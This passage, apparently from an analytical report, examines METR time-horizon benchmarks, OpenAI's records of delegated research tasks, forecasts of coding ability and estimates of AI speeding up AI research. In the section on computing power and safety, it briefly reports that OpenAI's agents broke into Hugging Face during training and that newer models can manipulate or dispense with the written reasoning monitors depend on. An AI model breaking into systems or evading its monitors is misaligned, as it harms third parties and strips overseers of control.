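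Requiring that no human intervened makes the standard stricter. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. Some of those interventions may have been a single sentence pointing the agent to the right file, which is little effort for a researcher who gets half a day's work in return. The November figures therefore understate how often delegation is worthwhile, and are closer to measuring how often a researcher can hand over a task and give it no further attention.

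OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, and success rates vary widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If these were the only two kinds of task and monitoring grew from 20% to 50% of the total, the average success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

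The rates could also understate gains in ability. The September report found that researchers gave agents higher-level and longer work as the year went on. Grouping tasks by length corrects for part of this, but a researcher who comes to trust an agent may also give it harder tasks of the same length. To separate changes in the models from changes in the tasks, OpenAI would have to give old and new models the same sample of tasks.

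Other figures in the November report show heavy use of agents but not what the agents produced. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. At list prices, the median researcher's usage was worth $2,400 a day. Both figures include agents' work on approaches that fail.

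OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. The respondents use these tools all day, but the choice was hypothetical, and the developers in METR's trial had also been sure that AI helped them. In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop".

Stronger evidence that agents are useful is that the researchers began asking colleagues for help less often. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts in a main channel for technical help also fell, and OpenAI didn't find that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. Agents are well suited to this kind of troubleshooting because they can usually tell whether the experiment now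 runs.

### Internal horizons and benchmark horizons

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used these records to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated the task length at which agents inside OpenAI and Google succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, benchmarks implied a task length 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google.

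Naam also compared the internal horizons with that of the best model available from any company on 1 September, which had an implied 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. If the first comparison used the same internal horizons, benchmarks implied horizons of between six and seven hours for the companies' own models. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each company's benchmark results with its own daily work.

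*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its model, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. It also found that some parts of the work were being automated, with people still involved.

The two kinds of horizon may measure human time differently, which alone could explain much of the gap between them. METR's times come from people new to the code. OpenAI describes its own only as the estimated time a human would take. If that human is one of its researchers, who already knows the project, the estimate for the same task would be much shorter. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes an insider 12 minutes would take a contractor between one hour and about three and a half hours.

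METR's 80% horizons may also be too long. If they are ten times too long, as one reanalysis argues, Naam's ratio for OpenAI falls from 33 to about 3. Together, the two corrections could remove the gap. Naam's figures are therefore poor evidence that agents are 33 times worse at real work than at benchmark tasks. They still give managers good reason not to expect an agent with a six-hour 80% horizon on benchmarks to finish four out of five six-hour tasks at work.

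One of the three objections Naam's post responds to is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the ideal measure. Naam estimated each model's horizon from its index score instead of using horizons METR had measured directly. Some estimate of this kind was unavoidable for the newest models, but the index covers much more than software, and the conversion adds error.

That error would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 came out about 14 months apart and differ by 20 points on the index, so if horizons double every four months, one doubling corresponds to about six points. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the index would have to overrate OpenAI's model by around 30 points. A smaller error is quite possible. ErnestScribbler found that horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were systematically off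 by as much as one person usually differs from another. Naam's 33-fold gap could then be anywhere from 14-fold to 76-fold.

The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so that data from OpenAI and Google miss the best agents. This can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with themselves, but it could weaken the claim that AI in general falls short of the forecasts. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data. Anthropic has instead published the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, which according to The Rundown AI was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It suggests a rapid change in how Anthropic works, but nobody can convert it into a success rate for tasks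 of a given length.

The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious of the three for a comparison at 80% success. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that can't be done, but researchers often delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible, such as reproducing a result that was a fluke or using data that no longer exists. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's usual curve, with a slope of 0.6, this cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, while the 50% horizon shrinks by only about a third. If more than 20% of the tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length.

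How much this excuses the agents depends on why the tasks are impossible. If the original result was a fluke, nobody could reproduce it, so an agent's failure isn't evidence of its ability. But if an agent fails because it lacks a password or doesn't know what a colleague decided last week, a human researcher would have got past the obstacle by asking. Such failures are part of the gap between benchmarks and real work, and reflect the same problem of missing context that Epoch AI found in emails. OpenAI could find out how common each kind is by having its researchers attempt a sample of the failed tasks by hand.

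Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of this over a slightly longer period. The table applies METR's curve to the two groups of tasks, assuming typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
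| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied slope | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 that Naam's ratios imply. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon was on course to double only every 19 months. Agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail, but the length of task they can complete dependably barely changed, so their success rate now falls more gradually as tasks get longer. One possible cause is that more of the remaining failures come from missing context or impossible requests, which can make a ten-minute task fail as easily as a long one.

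The 80% horizons are extrapolated from curves fitted to only two groups of tasks, and agents succeeded at less than half of the tasks in both. A small change in any of the four success rates, or a change in which tasks researchers delegated, would move the horizons considerably. Success rates for tasks of ten minutes to an hour would be a much better test of whether agents are becoming more dependable.

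## Extending the coding trend into the future

The best-known forecasts of AI coding ability extend METR's series of time horizons, which starts with models from 2019. Their results depend heavily on which models and tasks the forecaster starts from.

### From a trend to a date

A forecaster plots each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so going from one hour to two takes up as much space as going from ten hours to twenty. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, the points lie close to a straight line, and the forecaster extends that line past the newest model:

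h = h₀ × 2^(m/d)

Here h₀ is the horizon today, d is the doubling time in months, and h is the horizon m months from now.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, applies this method to 50% and 80% horizons. It finds when each line reaches a working day (8 hours), week (40 hours), month (167 hours) and year (2,000 hours). It then repeats the calculation 10,000 times with random samples of the models and reports the middle 90% of the results. Every sample uses horizons from the same set of tasks, so this range leaves out uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

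METR fits an exponential trend because it matched the models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear one did. It also fit better than hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The data can't rule out an S-shaped curve that flattens later, since the early part of such a curve looks exponential. Fitting an S-shaped curve now would be of little use, because tiny differences in the early data imply very different ceilings.

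### Estimates of the doubling time

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, which gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, known as TH2. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

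| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026, with TH2 tasks | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The January release shortened some estimates of the doubling time, but its estimate for the whole period since 2019 was still 196 days, or nearly six and a half months. Forecasters therefore have to decide how far back to start the trend. A recent start reflects current training methods better, but leaves few models to fit the trend to. TH1.1 covered only 14 models, 11 of which were the best available when they came out.

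The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days, and the new one shortened it by about a fifth. GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out 29 months apart, show how this happened. The new suite lowered the measured horizon of the first version of GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised that of GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. The increase between the two models was therefore 61-fold, or one doubling about every five months, compared with 26-fold on the old suite, or one doubling about every six months.

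METR considers the new suite an improvement but acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks. ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time is stable applies only to errors in timing the tasks, which affect the trend much less than changing the tasks does.

### Two years ahead at two speeds

Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Taking 40 hours as the starting point, the slowest and the latest estimates give these projections:

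| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 131 hours | 403 hours |
| After two years | 431 hours | 4,064 hours |
| Time to reach 2,000 hours | 39 months | 20 months |

After two years, the first projection gives a horizon of about two and a half months of full-time work, and the second gives about two years. An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the growth rate. If the true horizon today were 20 hours, every date in the forecast would be later by one doubling time, which is seven months at the slower rate and less than four at the faster one.

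There may be few 2,000-hour tasks to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra argued in March 2026 that most software projects that large are collections of jobs lasting a few weeks each. A person can't usefully split an hour of debugging among several colleagues, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and a year-long one nearly always needs dividing. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with one agent planning the work and others doing the pieces. Time horizons would then grow faster than any of these trend lines.

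Cotra doubts this would work completely. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole could itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap to run and can keep far more detailed plans and records than people have the patience for, so it might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

### A forecast for 2026 and its revision

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this a little in case the recent, faster growth continued.

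Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who had joined METR by the time of the March post, didn't take the number literally but was impressed by the individual results. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks rated at more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With ten months to go, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would by then exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

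GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about 40 hours by September, which is well above the January forecast and at the edge of the forecast's range. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 80 hours by the end of December, much closer to the revised guess than to the original. Both comparisons are rough, because "about a work week" is a rounded figure from a news report and was measured on a suite with different tasks.

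The same result is a rough test of the rates METR published in January. TH1.1 put Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. Ten months after that release, the long-run doubling time of 196 days would have led to a horizon of 15 hours. The doubling time of 131 days, based on models since 2023, would have led to 26 hours, and the 89 days based only on models since 2024 would have led to 56. The long-run rate was clearly too slow. The forecast from the post-2024 rate was too high by about the same proportion as the forecast from the post-2023 rate was too low.

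### Horizons above 16 hours

In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. It estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. The ends of the interval are 2.7 doublings apart, or ten months of progress at the faster rate and 19 months at the slower one. Mythos Preview could therefore have been roughly on trend or many months ahead of it.

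The suite's many short tasks can't narrow the interval. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post from April 2026, notes that Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks under four minutes and 94% of those between 16 minutes and about an hour. A model's results on tasks it almost always solves provide very little evidence about the task length at which it starts failing half the time. The post also criticised METR for not testing models in the companies' own coding products. Its writers withdrew that criticism after learning that METR had tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and found no significant difference.

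The post suggested spending more money on long tasks. METR staff replied that money wasn't the only obstacle. Collecting even the incomplete set of human times had taken several researcher-years, and one reply predicted that the difficulty would grow exponentially with task length. MirrorCode was meant to help, but models had partly saturated it before it was finished. Long tasks may also be less representative, since few jobs that take people more than 16 hours are fully self-contained.

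Choices in the analysis matter more as the suite runs out of hard tasks. Until March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every fitted curve too shallow. According to METR, removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public would cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that difference comes from a few tasks about improving AI training and software, on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks.

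Errors in estimating how long tasks take humans probably also inflate the newest models' time horizons. The tasks with the longest estimates are likely to include more overestimates than underestimates, just as the highest scores on an exam include some lucky ones. METR guesses that correcting for this could lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out any figure from zero to 60%.

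Such corrections can greatly change a trend drawn through two neighbouring models. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A rise from 5 to 12 hours in that time means a doubling every two months, while a rise to only 7 hours 11 minutes means a doubling time of just under five months. The correction makes little difference over a longer period. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 4.6 months with the higher figure and 5.0 with the lower one.

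None of this shows what happens beyond the longest tasks in TH1.1, which take humans about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty for AI should keep rising with the time a task takes humans as it has so far. If difficulty levelled off, as it does for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, a small improvement in a model could multiply its time horizon. If difficulty rose more steeply, the horizon could stall while the model kept improving.

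Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without reference to hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its hour estimates are wrong. A forecaster could then be fairly confident that ability will keep rising, but much less sure how many hours of human work that represents.

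### How far reliability lags behind

People who want to leave an agent unsupervised need to know when its 80% or 99% horizon will reach a useful length. That depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic curve describes this fall without explaining it. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation, in which an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

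p = 2^(−t/h)

A task as long as the 50% horizon h has a one-half chance of success, and a task twice as long has a one-quarter chance. For an 80% chance, t/h must equal log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. On the logistic curve with METR's usual slope of 0.6, it is a fifth. The two curves differ most on long tasks:

| Task length | Success, constant failure rate | Success, logistic curve |
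|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 77% |
| One half | 71% | 65% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% |
| Four times | 6% | 23% |

Measured 80% horizons are usually shorter than a third of the 50% horizon. On METR's first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27, less than a tenth as long. A single failure rate for all tasks can't produce a gap that wide, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can. If an agent's 50% horizon is ten hours on half the tasks and six minutes on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each kind, then across all the tasks its 50% horizon is about 29 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 4 minutes, roughly a seventh as long. Ord's explanation could therefore be right about individual tasks and still give the wrong ratio for a whole benchmark.

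METR tested a more flexible version of Ord's rule, the Weibull curve, in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. It predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the usual logistic curve, but a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best. If that slope stays fixed, the 80% horizon reaches any given length 2.3 doublings after the 50% horizon, or about eight months later at the recent rate. Under Ord's rule, the delay is about six months. For the 99% horizon, the delay is about 28 months with the fixed slope and about 22 months under Ord's rule.

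Both curves therefore imply that agents become dependable at tasks of a given length a fixed time after they start completing half of them, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to show a similar trend. OpenAI's records of delegated research give some reason to doubt this, because agents' 50% horizon in those records more than doubled between March and October while their 80% horizon barely changed. If the same happens on benchmarks, the delay will grow with each new model.

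### Whether the fast growth was temporary

Early in 2026, some forecasters argued that the rapid growth since 2024 came from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning. Laboratories had been using nearly all their training computing power for pretraining. If pretraining uses 100 units and reinforcement learning uses 1, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total only from 101 units to 110. The next tenfold increase raises it to 200, and the one after that to 1,100. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total. On this argument, the horizon should return to doubling about every seven months in 2026 or 2027.

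For a while in 2025, this seemed to be happening. METR measured time horizons of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out seven months later, a rate of one doubling every eight months. But Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 289 minutes. Using Opus 4.5 as the endpoint instead shortens the doubling time to about four and a half months.

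There was also evidence that reinforcement learning was less powerful than assumed in the argument. ryan_greenblatt had thought that a large expansion of it might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. By then, laboratories had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but progress was only about 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps.

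Later data don't show the predicted slowdown. At one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would have grown from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to about 24 hours by September, well short of the roughly 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra. This is suggestive at best, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain.

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed also counts against a slowdown. The published measurement is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares the year to October 2026 with the previous year, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, while Mowshowitz gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. Either way, the earlier period includes much of the time when reinforcement learning was supposedly producing its one-time gains.

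The argument could still be right about reinforcement learning. If most of the acceleration comes from AI's contribution to research, as METR thinks likely, a new source of progress may have replaced one that was running out. The evidence also comes from only one company.

Growth in total compute could slow too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adopts an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of horizon growth, with a range of 31% to 71%, and more compute accounts for the rest. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a 131-day doubling time would lengthen to about 285 days. The effect could be larger, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms. No one expects compute to stop growing immediately, but a forecast that extends the trend for five years also assumes that spending on compute will keep pace.

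### What the coding trend can forecast

By itself, the trend supports forecasts only about self-contained, checkable tasks like METR's, not about everyday work, where Naam argues that agents' horizons are far shorter. From a starting point of 40 hours, the 50% horizon can reasonably be expected to reach between 130 and 400 hours in a year. Allowing for a twofold error in the starting point in either direction widens that range to between 65 and 800 hours. The range for two years ahead is too wide to be of much use for planning.

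A forecast about another field needs a further assumption linking that field to coding. Suppose an insurer wants to know when an AI agent could investigate a disputed claim, which takes an experienced investigator a week. Models can already do some week-long software tasks, but that doesn't show they can do this one. The insurer would have to assume that the horizon for claims work trails the one for software by a known number of months, or grows at a known rate of its own.

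It would also have to assume that claims work has a meaningful horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes a human predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but they cite a 2026 study by Mertens and others that found it predicts success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A claim might take a week because the investigator has to read 3,000 pages, which an agent can do in minutes, or because a witness will talk only to someone they trust.

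The insurer could test these assumptions by giving each new leading model the same 50 closed cases and having the same investigators grade the results. The coding trend would help predict when models would make further progress in claims work if scores rose steadily as coding horizons lengthened, but not if scores stayed flat through several doublings.

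## How better coding can speed up AI research itself

Progress in coding may cause further AI progress through a feedback loop. AI researchers do much of their work through software, so a better coding agent may help them build a better model, which then becomes a still better coding agent. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months.

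Agents could also speed up research a good deal without setting off a chain reaction. If they make every project twice as fast and the effect stops there, the pace of progress doubles once. The more dramatic forecasts depend on each improvement leading to another.

### From an idea to a better model

A researcher might suspect that a model would learn more if its training text contained fewer near-duplicate documents. The researcher first has to decide whether this idea deserves time and chips ahead of others, then design the experiment, including what counts as a near-duplicate and how large a model to test. Someone then writes code to find the duplicates, trains one small model on the original text and a second on the text with fewer duplicates, and watches both runs for crashes. If the second model scores a point higher, the researcher has to work out whether that was luck and whether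 the gain would hold in a much larger model. Finally, colleagues have to agree to include the change in the next big training run.

Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases, roughly deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI used this scheme to classify the text that its researchers' agents produced between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. Every category then grew, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the text.

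In the example, agents would therefore help most in the middle, by writing the filter, launching the runs and fixing whatever breaks. They can also calculate the results, though GPT-6 Astra misread a pilot experiment at Epoch AI, which is a reason to check the conclusions. They do little to choose between ideas. The amount of text written is an imperfect guide to how much agents contribute, because a 200-word plan can direct a month of coding.

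### The limit set by the slower half

If a research project takes 100 hours of a researcher's time and half of that is coding, an agent that makes coding ten times faster cuts those 50 hours to 5. With the other 50 hours unchanged, the project takes 55 hours, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still take 50 hours, so the speed-up can't be more than twofold.

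Engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here f is the share of the work that gets faster, k is how many times faster it gets, and S is the speed-up of the whole. The usual reply to this limit is that agents also take over other steps, such as monitoring runs and analysing results, which raises f:

| Share of research time that agents speed up | Overall speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
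|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

Widening the share of research work that AI can speed up matters more than further gains in coding. Once coding takes only 5 of a project's 55 hours, making it another ten times faster speeds up the project by 9%. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

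Amdahl's law also assumes that researchers go on doing the same mix of work, but they may write more code once it becomes cheap. Instead of spending a day thinking about which definition of a near-duplicate to test, the researcher could have an agent test twelve. Kwa (2026), in a note whose assumptions some colleagues at METR dispute, models this with a standard economic formula:

U = M^β

β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, M is the increase in the amount of code they produce, and U is the increase in their research output. The formula assumes that AI helps with nothing except code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. If β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8, which is above the strict limit of two.

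The two calculations differ because Kwa assumes that extra code can replace some of the thinking. If every project needed code and thought in fixed proportions, researchers freed from coding could at most double their thinking, so they could use at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise in useful code is incompatible with fixed proportions. When Kwa varied how easily code replaces thought, the result stayed between about 2.6 and 3.1.

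The weak point is whether the extra code is useful. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, The Decoder reports. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's useful code grew only 4.4-fold, and if AI helps less with high-stakes code, Kwa's estimate falls to around two. Staff may also be producing code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as METR's example of a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa settles on about 2.5 as a reasonable estimate of the gain from coding agents alone.

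### Computing power, judgement and safety

Even if every researcher works 2.5 times as fast, the laboratory may not progress 2.5 times as fast, because it needs chips to run the experiments. An agent could write all twelve versions of the duplicate filter by lunchtime, but the twelve training runs would still have to wait for free machines. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

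speed-up of research = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With the same compute, a 2.8-fold gain for researchers makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling research speed would take a 3.5-fold gain. But compute is roughly tripling every year, which by this formula would multiply research speed by about 1.6 even if agents stopped improving. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026 as use of agents rose, but the company's compute had also grown significantly, so it is hard to tell how much agents contributed.

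Agents can ease this limit somewhat by writing more efficient code. If an agent makes a training script run twice as fast, it has in effect doubled the chips available for that experiment.

If agents can prepare fifty experiments but a laboratory has only enough chips to run five, a researcher with good judgement about which five to run may become more valuable. In METR's open-ended tests, current models were weak at such choices, and in June METR judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

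Safety problems can also slow research. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, it restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. OpenAI's chip allocation for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by a further 59% within a week, but researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models, so the total barely changed. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress. Monitors rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, which newer models can manipulate or do without.

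### Timing people on one research task

The most controlled evidence on how much research speeds up with better agents is a small experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tunes a model, or trains an existing model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

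All participants had AI and did the same task, so the design avoids the selection problems of METR's second developer trial. But the result measures only what a newer model adds to an older one, which could be much less than the benefit of having AI at all.

It also covers only one task, which suits agents well because success can be measured with a clock. If such tasks made up half of research and nothing else got faster, doing them 1.8 times as fast would make research as a whole only 1.3 times as fast. The time saved may also be overstated, because most of the easy improvements to a script usually come early. People with Opus 4.6 may have spent their last few hours on very small gains, in which case a slightly better result with Fable 5 would look like a large saving of time.

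### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Kahn describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. Such a system would have to make decisions and do design work that researchers now mostly do themselves.

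The first goal is much easier to meet because the work can be done "under human direction." In OpenAI's November figures, agents still failed at or needed help with most tasks of four to eight hours, so a task of several days would normally need repeated guidance.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. This figure measures effort, including work on approaches that fail, though Kahn presents it as more than three days of research output for every day that people work. Use varied widely, with the median researcher using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices and those at the 90th percentile using more than $7,000.

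OpenAI itself thinks the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with these measures. Its report is good evidence that researchers' daily work has changed, but it doesn't measure whether the company's models are improving faster.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR tried to measure that directly at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR, which runs on donations and takes no payment for such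 work. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

METR drew on all this material to reach its central estimate of twice the earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. This estimate is a judgement, and the main published measurement behind it is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

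When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may arise because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The index mostly measures tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not hold for messier work.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress has gone from one unit a year to two, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra unit, progress without AI would now be about 1.2 units a year, so AI would be making it about 1.7 times as fast. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

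Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on redacted evidence. METR also writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report might not show whether the figure is right.

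Anthropic had already come close to the same number. In a public report that August, it described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that document. Both estimates rely on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be.

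The difference between "less than two" and "about two" matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. The threshold is met if capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

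### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, because a model's abilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. Cotra estimates that if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because AI may not be responsible for the whole doubling.

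Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress speeds up by the square root of the increase in labour. A two- to threefold speed-up in methods therefore requires people to work four to nine times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the requirement to about tenfold. This is far above Kwa's 2.5, but Kwa used code data from the second quarter of 2026 and left out help with work other than coding.

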